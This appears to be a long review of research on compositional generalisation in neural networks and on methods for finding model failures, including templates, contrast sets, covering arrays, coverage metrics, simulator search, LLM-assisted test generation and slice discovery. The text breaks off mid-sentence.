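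The grammar has three rules: "thrice" repeats a disc three times, "surround" places one disc on both sides of another, and "after" swaps two parts. Lake and Baroni had tested a string of the form "x surround x after x thrice", where x is the held-out word, which the study examples show only on its own, and the network succeeded. When Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced the first x with a familiar word, the network gave the intended answer in only 1,993 of 4,320 cases (46%). Accuracy varied with the colour the held-out word stood for, from 62% for green to 16% for yellow.

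Another 1,045 answers fit a defensible grouping of the words that differs from the grammar's. Counting them as correct raises the score to 70%. Other strings among the 100 may also have a second reading, in which case some answers to the 25 strings that were always marked wrong would be reasonable. The dependence on colour is harder to justify, because no reading of the string treats yellow differently from other colours.

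The network was also limited to the kinds of rules in its training data, whose outputs were always between two and eight discs long. It could learn a new word that meant "repeat three times", but not one that meant "repeat nine times" or one that left a single disc unchanged. It failed even when it only had to copy the exact answer from the study examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network on shorter and longer rules but with no rules of length four, and it could not reliably apply them. Like longer inputs, these tests add columns to the factor grid, so they are harder than the "jump" test. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people to have no difficulty with these tests, but nobody has checked.

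Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a reply. In private correspondence, Lake suggested shuffling the study examples, in case their fixed order had caused the errors. Shuffling raised the share of intended answers on the closely examined string from 46% to 64%, or to 86% if answers matching the second reading also count. Goodale and Mascarenhas take the improvement as a sign of fragility, since the order of the examples carries no information.

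*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), a separate critique, also reports examples on which the network fails, and explains why reliability matters in this dispute. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument concerns what networks do by default, so one successful network does not answer it, but a training method that dependably produced systematic networks would. The perfect score on ten queries from the best of ten runs is weak evidence that the training method is dependable.

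### More data or more varied data?

In 2025, Uselis and colleagues tested whether the gap closes by itself as training sets grow. They used grids with n values per factor, where each value occurs in k combinations during training. With n = 3 and k = 2, for example, six of the nine cells contain training pictures. They trained a standard image network from scratch on five collections of pictures under favourable conditions, including choosing the best stage of training by its score on the test set.

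In this small grid, the networks were almost perfect on combinations they had seen in training, but Uselis and his co-authors report that accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen ones. The drop was about 78% for recognising digits in images of coloured digits. The drops varied by factor, and in every dataset accuracy on at least one factor fell by only 3% to 17%.

They then used four times as many training pictures without adding combinations, and accuracy on unseen combinations still dropped by 60% to 80%. The experiment used k = 1, so every colour occurred with a single shape, and more pictures of the same kind could not separate colour from shape. The result shows that more pictures can't replace missing information, but it doesn't show whether they help when most combinations are present.

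The rubber cylinder experiments do address that case, because each split removes only one pair of values. Berlot-Attwell and his co-authors increased the training set from 25,000 to 560,000 examples. Accuracy on held-out pairs generally rose, but so did accuracy on seen pairs, and the average gap between them levelled off at 5 to 6 points.

The results follow a strong pattern that the average doesn't show. Berlot-Attwell and co-authors define attribute diversity as the number of possible combinations of the two factors. Objects come in two sizes, two materials, three shapes and eight colours, so a held-out pair of material and shape has a diversity of 2 × 3 = 6, and a pair of colour and shape has a diversity of 24.

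| Factors of the held-out pair | Attribute diversity | Gap with plenty of training data |
|---|---|---|
| material and shape, or size and shape | 6 | 7 to 14 points |
| material and colour, or size and colour | 16 | near zero |
| colour and shape | 24 | near zero |

The gap closes as diversity increases, even though the training sets are the same size and so contain fewer examples of each combination. A likely explanation is that a network can learn a few combinations one by one, but learning the two factors separately works better when there are many.

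But all the high-diversity pairs include colour, which might be easier. To check this, Berlot-Attwell and his co-authors used only colour and shape and varied the number of combinations in training between 4 and 24. The gap again grew as diversity fell. Their models are old and rely on a pretrained object detector that may already encode some information about shapes and colours.

Uselis and his co-authors found the same effect in their grids. Accuracy on unseen combinations improved when they filled more cells, and also when they added values to each factor while keeping the total number of pictures fixed. It depended heavily on how much of the grid the training data covered:

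| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|
| under 10% | about chance |
| 25% to 75% | 60% to 80% |
| over 75% | above 90% on most collections |

At the top of this range, the networks' internal features were also close to linearly factored. Two combinations per value are enough in principle once a network has such features, but a network trained from scratch seems to need most of the grid to develop them.

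Redhardt, Akram and Schug conclude more optimistically in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) that larger models and more data can be enough if the training data covers the space of tasks well. Pruthi and colleagues place this condition, known as connected support, in a family of requirements that every part should occur in training and in sufficiently varied combinations. The disagreement with Uselis and his co-authors is smaller than the title suggests, because scaling failed for them where the data did not determine the answer. The plateau that Berlot-Attwell and his co-authors found is harder to reconcile with this conclusion, because their training sets lacked only one pair. Two materials and three shapes may be too few to count as good coverage, or their models may have been too small.

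Large pretrained image models do better on these tests. Uselis and his co-authors took CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and fitted classifiers to their features using two combinations per value. In every dataset the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on some factor, but none was perfect throughout. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation. Both improved when the classifiers were trained on more combinations.

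### When is a combination new?

All these tests assume that a combination missing from the training data is new to the model. Pruthi and her co-authors showed that it may not be, because two different sequences of operations can compute the same thing. Their results depend heavily on when two sequences count as equivalent. They ran pairs of sequences on 1,000 inputs and called a pair equivalent if the outputs matched often enough. Then they trained transformers on final outputs only and varied the threshold:

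| Share of matching outputs needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy when no test sequence has an equivalent in training | Accuracy when all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

With a threshold of 95%, two sequences that agree on 90% of inputs count as different. A test sequence can therefore count as new even if it closely matches one in training, and the model scores 84%. With a threshold of 1%, test sequences no longer have close matches in training, and the score falls close to zero. The choice of threshold can therefore determine whether a researcher concludes that the model generalises well or barely at all.

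Pruthi and her co-authors also tested a set of operations without any such overlap, in which each operation replaces every letter with another according to a random table. Models trained on final outputs scored zero on new sequences, even those with only two operations. Models trained to write down the result of each step were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length as those in training, but did well at other lengths only when these were close to the training length. So the same small architecture can fail completely or succeed almost completely on the same combinations, depending on whether it learns the intermediate steps.

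Pruthi and her co-authors found a similar effect of equivalence in Llama3-8B, a pretrained language model. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tests, includes a task in which the model predicts a program's output. It often contains several programs that do the same job. They fine-tuned the model on a fixed number of examples and varied whether these included other programs for the jobs in the test. Accuracy rose substantially when the examples included such programs and only minimally when they did not. The pattern held when they replaced function names with random strings, so the model was not simply linking names to answers.

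This evidence is less clean than the evidence from the artificial tasks because the programs differ in length, structure and libraries, and a few jobs improved without any equivalent in the fine-tuning data. Pruthi and her co-authors therefore do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement.

### What the usual tasks leave out

A model could also pass all of these tests and still be poor at combining what it knows. In SCAN and COGS, the input states what to combine and in which order, and the parts hardly affect one another. For example, "jump" means the same thing before "twice" as it does before "left". *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) introduces a puzzle without these simplifications. The model sees two six-by-six boards of digits and must find a series of moves that turns one into the other. Each move shifts or swaps rows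 or columns, or rotates a small block, so a later move can undo part of an earlier one.

Seven transformers were trained on 30 million random puzzles of up to nine moves. The largest solved 79.6% of new puzzles from a similar random source, which also included longer ones. It solved 55.3% of a specially built set, in which many puzzles contain short patterns of moves that mostly cancel out, changing only a few digits. On the hardest third of that set, with nine to twelve moves, it solved 15.8%. A clear difference between the random and specially built puzzles remained among those of nine moves or fewer, so length doesn't fully explain it.

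Qi and his co-authors then put the simplifications back. When the moves acted on separate parts of the board, the largest model's score rose from 55.3% to 78.4%, about the level of the ordinary test. When they supplied every move except the last, it rose only to 65.3%. They describe both scores as roughly back to the ordinary level, but the second reaches it only if the model may submit eight answers and one correct answer is enough. The result about interacting parts is therefore stronger. The special puzzles may also be hard partly because random training puzzles seldom contain patterns that cancel out, which would make this another case of rare combinations.

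### Models with unknown training data

Controlled splits are much harder to build for large language models, because a researcher can remove "jump twice" from a fine-tuning set but not from the web pages used for pretraining. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues that avoids this problem by replacing the critical words with ones the model had not seen in pretraining. The scores of pretrained models dropped drastically, while those of models trained from scratch did not.

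The drop shows that the pretrained models' original scores depended on familiarity with the words, but not that the models had seen the held-out combinations. Inflation of those scores by earlier exposure is the natural explanation, but a pretrained model may also handle invented words badly just because it knows ordinary words well and has never learned the invented ones. The replacement makes no difference to a model trained from scratch, because every word is new to it at first.

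Another approach is to accept that some of the test combinations may have leaked into the pretraining data. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) compares pretrained models' scores on a random split and on a split with new combinations. The models scored much higher on the random split. Leakage would normally make this gap smaller, so a gap is good evidence of a generalisation failure, but the absence of one could be due to recall.

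Results on model size are also mixed. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues that compared pretrained language models of different sizes on translating sentences into formal representations. When fine-tuned, larger models did no better than smaller ones on new combinations and sometimes did worse. When the examples were given in the prompt instead, larger models did better than smaller ones, but smaller fine-tuned models still outperformed them. The models tested are several generations old.

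The small-model results are a poor guide to frontier models, the most capable ones available. The largest model that Qi and his co-authors trained has 88 million parameters, about a ninetieth of the size of Llama3-8B, which is itself far from the frontier. Lake and Baroni tested GPT-4 on their artificial-language task in 2023, and Goodale and Mascarenhas cite its score of 58%. That is a real failure on held-out combinations, because the task uses invented words with arbitrary meanings, so GPT-4 could recall little from the web. But the result is three years old, and current frontier models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the experiments of Pruthi and her co-authors, training on such steps raised accuracy from zero to near-perfect.

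Tests with invented words and rules are still the cleanest option when the tester doesn't know what a model was trained on, because the tester controls every example of the language that the model sees. These tests measure whether a model can combine things it has just learned from a prompt. Testing whether it can also combine things it learned in pretraining, such as two medical facts that no document mentions together, requires some knowledge of the training data.

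## How can test inputs be constructed to expose failures?

A controlled split requires a training set that the researcher can edit, but most testers have only a finished model. If they can name the factors that might matter, they can still build inputs for particular combinations of those factors instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample. They must also know the right answer for each input, which is often harder than building the input.

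### Templates and minimal pairs

A template is a sentence with slots to fill. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made templates a central part of CheckList, their method for testing language models. One template checks whether a model that rates the sentiment of a sentence can handle negation:

I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}.

Combining two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three nouns ("food", "flight" and "service") gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". The correct label for all twelve is "negative". A model that labels everything negative would pass, so the tester should add the six sentences without a negation, such as "I love the food", and expect "positive". "I love the food" and "I didn't love the food" form a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one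 factor and require different labels.

CheckList has three types of test. Google's commercial sentiment model, as it stood in 2019 and 2020, failed many of each:

| Type of test | Example | Expected answer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food." | negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | same as before | 20.8% |
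| Directional expectation | add "You are lame." to a tweet to an airline | no more positive than before | 34.6% |

The last two types compare a model's answers before and after a change to the input, so they work on text that nobody has labelled. Software engineers call such tests metamorphic. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) cites recent uses of them to find factual errors and to test dialogue systems. A model that gives every input the same rating passes all of these tests, so they can't replace labelled ones.

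Results also depend on how finely the tester divides a factor. RoBERTa failed only 7.2% of tests like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". It failed 30.2% when neutral words separated the negation from the praise, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". A tester who used only the first kind of test might have concluded that RoBERTa handled negation well.

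Some failures come from the test itself. RoBERTa failed 81.8% of tests on plainly neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian". But its fine-tuning data had only positive and negative labels, and Ribeiro and his co-authors counted an answer as neutral if the model's probability of "positive" fell between one third and two thirds. The model may have failed because nobody had trained it to give probabilities in that range, not because it misunderstood the sentences.

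Templates tend to produce short, uniform sentences. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, instead had experts make small edits to real test examples that usually changed the right answer. One example pairs photographs with the true statement that one of them shows two similar chow dogs face to face. Changing "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three" makes the statement false. Almost everything else stays the same, so a model that uses a shortcut based on the unchanged parts gives the same answer to both versions and must get one of them wrong.

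Gardner and his co-authors made such contrast sets for ten datasets, and models' scores fell by up to 25%. For many of the datasets, one person could produce about 1,000 edited examples in a week. The team also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every example right. Consistency can't be compared directly with accuracy, because a model that gets each example right 90% of the time, independently, will get all of a set of four right only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time.

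"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" advises against automating edits that change the answer, because a program that could supply the new answer would usually need to be able to do the task already. It also notes that a contrast set, a group of slightly edited versions of a test input, can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model is right about every similar input that nobody wrote.

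### Covering every pair

Templates with many slots soon produce more inputs than anyone can check. Suppose a tester adds four backgrounds to the grid of four colours and four shapes. There are now 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, but 16 pictures are enough to include every pair of values:

| | triangle | square | circle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | grass | sand | snow | water |
| blue | sand | snow | water | grass |
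| green | snow | water | grass | sand |
| yellow | water | grass | sand | snow |

In this table, the values of each factor are numbered from 0 to 3, and the picture with colour i and shape j has background (i + j) mod 4, the remainder when i + j is divided by 4. Each background therefore occurs once in every row and column, so it appears with every colour and every shape exactly once.

The t-way coverage of a dataset is the share of all value combinations of any t factors that appear in it:

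t-way coverage = (t-way combinations in the dataset) / (possible t-way combinations)

The three pairs of factors here have 16 value pairs each, or 48 in total. Each picture contains three value pairs, so full two-way coverage requires at least 16 pictures. A set of tests that contains every t-way combination is called a covering array, an idea that *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) traces to the statistical design of experiments.

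If a model always fails on red objects in snow, whatever their shape, the array's red circle in snow will expose the failure. But the array may miss a failure confined to a single triple, such as green stars on water, because its only green star is on sand. The array contains 16 of the 64 triples, so a triple chosen at random has a one in four chance of being included.

A failed test can have several possible causes. If only the red circle in snow fails, the problem could be red circles, red in snow, circles in snow, or only the combination of all three. Changing one value at a time helps to separate these. For example, if a red circle on grass also fails, the problem is probably red circles, since red on grass and circles on grass each passed elsewhere in the array.

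One picture per test may also be too few, because a model often fails on only some of the pictures that show a given combination. If it gets 30% of pictures of red objects in snow wrong, a test with one picture will miss the problem 70% of the time, and a test with ten will miss it about 3% of the time.

Covering every pair of values instead of every combination saves more tests as the number of factors grows, and the savings grow quickly. Ten factors with four values each have about a million combinations but only 720 pairs of values. An average test covers one sixteenth of the remaining pairs, so always picking the test that covers the most of them will cover all 720 within 102 tests. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) cites studies of ordinary software in which testing combinations of two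 to four factors could find more than 90% of failures, though learned models may not follow the same pattern.

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested a model on small combinations of input alterations and tried to predict the results for larger ones. The alterations, such as blurring or darkening a picture, should not change the answer, and each has six levels from none to severe. Three kinds of alteration give 6³ = 216 settings, of which 91 involve at most two alterations at once. They ran those 91 and trained a second model on the results to predict the other 125.

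If the alterations acted independently, a classifier with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate alterations would have an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. The second model can also learn how pairs of alterations depart from this rule. Arif and her co-authors report an aggregate error of less than 7% across five image and language tasks. But the error reached 10.9 points on one task in the region where all three alterations were moderate to severe, and all of the results in that region were predictions. They acknowledge that a failure that appears only when three alterations are combined could mislead the method, and suggest running some of the larger tests as a check.

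Severe combinations can also make an input unrecognisable, so no reasonable model could answer correctly. TestifAI can exclude inputs that score badly on a measure of realism, but a recognisable picture and an unrecognisable one can have the same score.

Full coverage also applies only to the factors the tester listed. If every star in the 16 pictures is well inside the frame, the array won't reveal that the model mislabels stars cut off by the edge.

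### Do coverage measures track faults?

Coverage can also show which test inputs are new relative to a training set. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, its average brightness, and its position on a map of 25 regions. The map came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct the images from them. They called an image uncovered if at least one of the six pairs of its factor values never occurred in the training data.

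| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

Coverage therefore picked out harder images even among those with the same rotation. The map may explain part of this, since a rotated 7 can be uncovered because it lands in a region that held no 7s in training, perhaps because it now looks like another digit. But the region alone wasn't enough to identify the harder images. When Cody and his co-authors counted every image in a region as uncovered if any image there was, the difference between covered and uncovered images shrank, and at 75° and 90° it reversed.

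They presented these results as a reply to critics of coverage, most of whom had studied a different measure, neuron coverage. This is the share of a network's units that a test set activates above some threshold. It can be very easy to maximise. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two images were enough to activate every unit of a small digit classifier.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that the earlier successes of structural coverage measures probably came from how testers searched for adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered to cause errors) rather than from high coverage. Their initial experiments with natural inputs found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of inputs the network got wrong. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron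 coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, found that increasing neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and made the inputs less natural. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found, in a small experiment with 200 test sets, a correlation of −0.54 between a more elaborate coverage measure and the share of adversarial inputs.

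The number of wrong answers is a poor measure of a test set's quality. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that many failing inputs usually share a cause. For example, a hundred failures on red objects in snow reveal one problem, while ten unrelated failures may reveal ten.

Cody and his co-authors claimed that their results clearly falsify the finding of Li and colleagues. As rotation increased from 0° to 90°, accuracy fell from 99% to 17%, while their coverage measure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose steadily from 0 to 0.28. This reply is weaker than they suggest. They measured coverage of the inputs and justified the comparison by treating the inputs as the network's first layer. The correlation also disappeared when they left out the map, because the other factors barely change with rotation. The share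 of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from training is a better measure of what was new to the network, but it stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 for every rotation, with no steady trend.

In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, Cody and Freeman (2023) extended the work to six datasets. They measured how many training combinations were missing from the correctly classified test examples and from the misclassified ones, and found a difference in almost every case. They also transformed the data to move different classes further apart, which increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons and reduced it in three.

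But set size may explain much of this result. A smaller set of examples will usually lack more of the training combinations, whatever it contains, and most of the classifiers made far fewer errors than correct predictions. The only classifier that showed almost no difference had 48% accuracy, so its two sets were about the same size.

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) criticise a recent coverage measure based on the variance of each unit's outputs. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a unit, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the measured coverage falls even though there are more tests. They note that researchers have mostly judged coverage measures on adversarial examples and still lack a comprehensive benchmark of real faults. They also report that one input-based measure,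 which counts combinations of features learned by a network, correlates strongly with fault detection. For now, coverage shows what a test set leaves out more reliably than it predicts how many faults the set will find.

### Searching simulators and image generators

A covering array is fixed in advance, whereas a search uses earlier results to choose the next test. Tuncali and his co-authors combined the two methods in a driving simulator. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of a parked car as an automated car approaches. The researchers varied the speeds, the automated car's position in its lane, the model and colour of the parked car, and the colours of the pedestrian's clothes.

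A search needs a score that measures how close a passing test came to failing. For a rule such as "keep a gap between the cars", the score can be the smallest gap during the run, with a negative value for a violation. An optimiser then changes the scenario to push the score below zero.

In one study, a car broke the no-collision rule in 67 of 195 simulations chosen with a covering array. Simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that improve the score, then found five more failures starting from seven of the cases that had passed. The array found far more failures, but turning passes into failures is harder.

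The simulator also showed that failures could depend on combinations of factors. The object detector found both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When the car and trousers were both white, it missed the car. With a different model of white car, it found the car but missed the pedestrian, so "white cars" would be a poor description of the problem.

Some collisions were not the car's fault, since a vehicle that runs a red light fast enough can be impossible to avoid. A rule against all collisions would wrongly count these as failures. Tuncali and his co-authors therefore added a rule that counts a collision only if a sensor had failed to detect or correctly locate a visible object shortly before. They acknowledge that this shows only that the sensor error and the collision occurred close together in time. The failure rate of about a third is also weak evidence about real cars, because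 the simulation used rendered images, simple sensor models and a basic controller.

A similar search can use an image generator instead of a three-dimensional scene. The generator turns a text description or a list of numbers into a picture. The search changes this input, runs the classifier on the new picture and keeps changes that make the right answer less likely. Arif and her co-authors cite earlier work that applied combinatorial testing to a generator's internal numbers. These numbers often have no obvious meaning, so a tester may find a failing picture without knowing which region of the input space it represents.

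The expected answer for a generated image is less reliable than for a simulated one, because a simulator records every object it places in the scene. If a tester asks a generator for a red triangle in snow and gets a red square, a classifier that correctly answers "square" will appear to fail. Such mistakes may be most common for rare combinations, which the tester most wants to check but which seldom appear in the generator's training data.

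### Tests proposed by a language model

A language model can suggest factors as well as combinations of them. In AdaTest (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), the tester starts with a few examples and a language model proposes similar ones. The program runs these on the model under test, and the tester keeps the valid failures as examples for the next round. To test a sentiment model, for instance, the tester might start with "I didn't love the food", and the language model might propose "I can't say the flight was a disappointment". If the sentiment model labels this sentence negative, the language model can propose other sentences that deny a negative word in the next round.

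According to *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), AdaTest made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) extended AdaTest into AdaTest++, which gives users more support with tasks such as grouping failures and testing hypotheses about them.

Automated auditing uses language models for more of this loop. An auditor model receives a description of the behaviour to look for and writes messages to the model under test, often over many turns, adapting to the replies. A judge model then scores the conversation against written criteria, and the highest-scoring conversations guide further tests. This method can test behaviour that has no single correct answer, but the results depend on the criteria and on how well the judge applies them.

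Even a few tests with wrong expected answers can produce more apparent failures than the model's real mistakes do. Suppose a language model proposes 1,000 yes-or-no tests, 30 of them with the wrong expected answer, and the model under test answers 98% of questions correctly. It will fail about 19 of the 970 valid tests. It will also appear to fail about 29 of the 30 faulty ones, because its correct answers won't match the expected ones. About 60% of the apparent failures are then errors in the tests, and a search that bases new tests on those failures will produce more faulty tests. Someone therefore has to check the failures before the next round.

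Automated auditing has a further weakness if the auditor, the judge and the model under test learned from similar data. The auditor may never generate a kind of input that all three handle badly, and if it does, the judge may mark the wrong answer as correct. Games avoid this judging error because the rules determine who won, so an adversary trained to beat a Go program doesn't need a judge.

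## How can failures be found in existing data?

Slice discovery searches existing labelled examples for groups on which the model does badly. Unlike constructed tests, it does not require someone to name the factors to vary, so it can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. However, it can only find failures among inputs that have been collected.

### The formal problem

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, start with a fixed model, a loss ℓ that measures how wrong each of its answers is, and a validation set, meaning labelled examples that the model did not train on. The task is to find a slicing function g, which returns 1 for members of the slice and 0 for all other examples, such that

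E[ℓ | g = 1] > E[ℓ] + ε

The average loss in the slice must exceed the overall average loss by more than a margin ε. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. With an overall error rate of 5% and a margin of 10 percentage points, a slice qualifies if its error rate is above 15%.

The slice must also be coherent, meaning that its members share a property somebody can describe. Otherwise the problem would be trivial, because the set of all misclassified examples has an error rate of 100%.

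*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares the slice with the rest of the data, whereas Yu and colleagues compare it with the whole dataset. If the slice makes up a share w of the data, the gap to the whole is (1 − w) times the gap to the rest. The two gaps are therefore nearly equal for small slices, but for a slice containing half the data, the gap to the whole is only half the gap to the rest.

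Training data is a poor place to look for failures because networks often fit it almost perfectly. For example, if a network relies on a shortcut but has memorised the training pictures where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, its mistakes appear only on new pictures.

### Searching recorded attributes

Some data comes with recorded attributes, such as the columns of a table. A slice can then be defined by a conjunction like "colour = green and shape = star". If there are three attributes with four values each, a slice can fix each attribute to one of its values or leave it free. This gives 5³ − 1 = 124 possible slices, excluding the case where every attribute is free. Ten such attributes give about 9.8 million.

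Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, search this space for the slices with the highest score:

score = α(e_S / e − 1) − (1 − α)(n / |S| − 1)

Here e_S is the slice's error rate, e is the overall error rate, |S| is the number of examples in the slice, and n is the number in the whole dataset. The first term rewards a high error rate, the second penalises a small slice, and α sets the balance between them.

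Suppose a model makes 500 errors on 10,000 validation pictures, an error rate of 5%:

| Slice | Pictures | Errors | Error rate | Score at α = 0.95 | Score at α = 0.9 | Score at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stars | 2,500 | 300 | 12% | 1.18 | 0.96 | **0.08** |
| green stars | 625 | 200 | 32% | 4.38 | **3.36** | −0.72 |
| green stars in snow | 125 | 75 | 60% | **6.50** | 2.00 | −16.00 |

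For green stars at α = 0.9, for example, the score is 0.9 × (32/5 − 1) − 0.1 × (10,000/625 − 1) = 4.86 − 1.5 = 3.36. Each of the three slices ranks first at one of the settings. "Green stars in snow" is the most precise description of what the model gets wrong but accounts for only 75 of the 500 errors. "Stars" accounts for 300, but collecting more stars at random would mostly yield pictures that the model already handles.

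The published algorithm lists 0.5 as the default for α, but at that value no slice can score above zero, as the algorithm requires. The score becomes half of (e_S / e − n / |S|), and the first ratio can never be larger than the second because a slice cannot contain more errors than the whole dataset. Sagadeeva and Boehm used 0.95 in most of their experiments.

They also set a minimum slice size, by default 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. Suppose 20 of the green stars in snow run off the edge of the picture, and the model gets 18 of them wrong. At α = 0.99 this slice would score 11.84, higher than the 10.10 for all green stars in snow, but it is smaller than the minimum of 100 pictures.

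The search begins with single attributes and adds one at a time. A slice can't contain more examples or more errors than any broader slice that includes it. If only 80 pictures show snow and that is too few, the program can skip every combination that includes snow. It can also use the counts for the broader slices to calculate the highest score a combination could reach, and skip the combination if that score is too low. Error rates alone wouldn't limit the score this way, because a model can fail much more often on green stars than on either green objects or stars in general.

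This pruning never discards one of the highest-scoring slices, so the result is exact up to the number of attributes searched. On one dataset with 192 million rows, the search covered combinations of up to six attributes in under 45 minutes on a cluster. But only 209 of the dataset's 75.6 million attribute values were common enough to consider. With a minimum slice size of 1%, a slice of that dataset needs almost two million rows, so the search can miss failures that affect many inputs.

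Other methods make the trade-off differently. Slice Finder, from *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), prefers slices with few attributes and leaves out any slice if a broader version already meets its thresholds. If "stars" qualified in the example, Slice Finder would not report "green stars in snow". Sagadeeva and Boehm object that this rule can hide the worst slices. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the performance gap by the slice's size raised to a chosen power. With the error rates above, a power of 1 ranks stars first of the three, ½ ranks green stars first, and 0 ranks green stars in snow first. *SubROC* then tests the slices it finds on separate data, because a search through many combinations will turn up some that look bad by chance.

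### Clustering similar examples

Pictures and texts rarely come with all their attributes recorded, but a program can generate the missing ones. *HiBug2* (2025) tags examples automatically and searches combinations of tags for failures. Another approach, used in Domino by Eyuboglu and colleagues, is to represent each example as a feature vector and look for clusters with many errors.

1. A pretrained network such as CLIP assigns each picture a position in a space where similar pictures lie close together. It also assigns positions to phrases, so "a star in snow" should lie near pictures of stars in snow.
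2. A mixture model divides the pictures into groups. It assumes that each group has its own typical position, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predicted labels.
3. The program averages the positions in each group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase that best matches what remains. For a group of stars in snow, subtracting the average star should leave something close to snow.

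The second step chooses the groups that make the data most probable. For a picture with position z, true label y and predicted label ŷ, the quantity to maximise is the logarithm of

Σⱼ P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ

where j runs over the groups. If γ is zero, the model ignores labels and clusters by appearance alone. A larger γ favours groups whose members share a true label and a prediction, such as stars that the classifier calls circles.

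In Domino, coherence is a by-product of the clustering, but Yu and colleagues measure it directly. They link each example to its nearest neighbours in the feature space, count the links between members of a slice, and divide by the slice's size. They call the result manifold compactness, because links between neighbours follow the curved surface, or manifold, on which the data is thought to lie.

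Their algorithm gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The weights may add up to no more than a chosen share of the dataset. The examples with the largest weights form the slice, and the algorithm can remove them and run again to find another.

Suppose the algorithm is choosing between two sets of 100 pictures. The first has 100 scattered errors with 50 links between them, and the second has 70 errors and 600 links. With λ = 0, the first set scores higher, by 100 to 70. With λ = 0.1, the second scores higher, by 130 to 105, even though the model gets 30 of its pictures right. But the algorithm selects its full quota of pictures whether or not the model has a systematic failure, so someone still has to check the slice's error rate and look at its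 members.

Yu and colleagues tried the method on a network that predicts whether the person in a photograph has blond hair. The network was right about 76.4% of blond people overall but only 33.8% of those in the slice the method found, and the sampled pictures from that slice all showed men. On photographs of traffic, the method found slices of pedestrians and traffic lights at night. Pictures chosen for their high loss alone showed no clear pattern in either case.

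But a property shared by the examples in a slice may not describe the failure. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a discovered slice may contain only some of the examples that fit its description, and that the model often does not underperform on the full set of matching examples. Suppose a cluster labelled "snow" contains 50 pictures of objects in snow, 40 of them misclassified. If the validation set has 1,000 pictures with snow and the model gets only 60 of them wrong, snow is not the problem. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) examined whether people form correct hypotheses from such slices.

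### Starting from a description

A program can avoid part of this problem by proposing a description first, then finding every example that fits it and checking the model's errors on them. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for object detection, where a model locates objects in a photograph.

A language model first lists conditions that are likely to cause trouble, such as "bicycle at night". Further hypotheses come from captions of regions in a sample of the photographs. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, then judges whether each region fits each hypothesis. The matching score compares its preference for the answers "yes" and "no":

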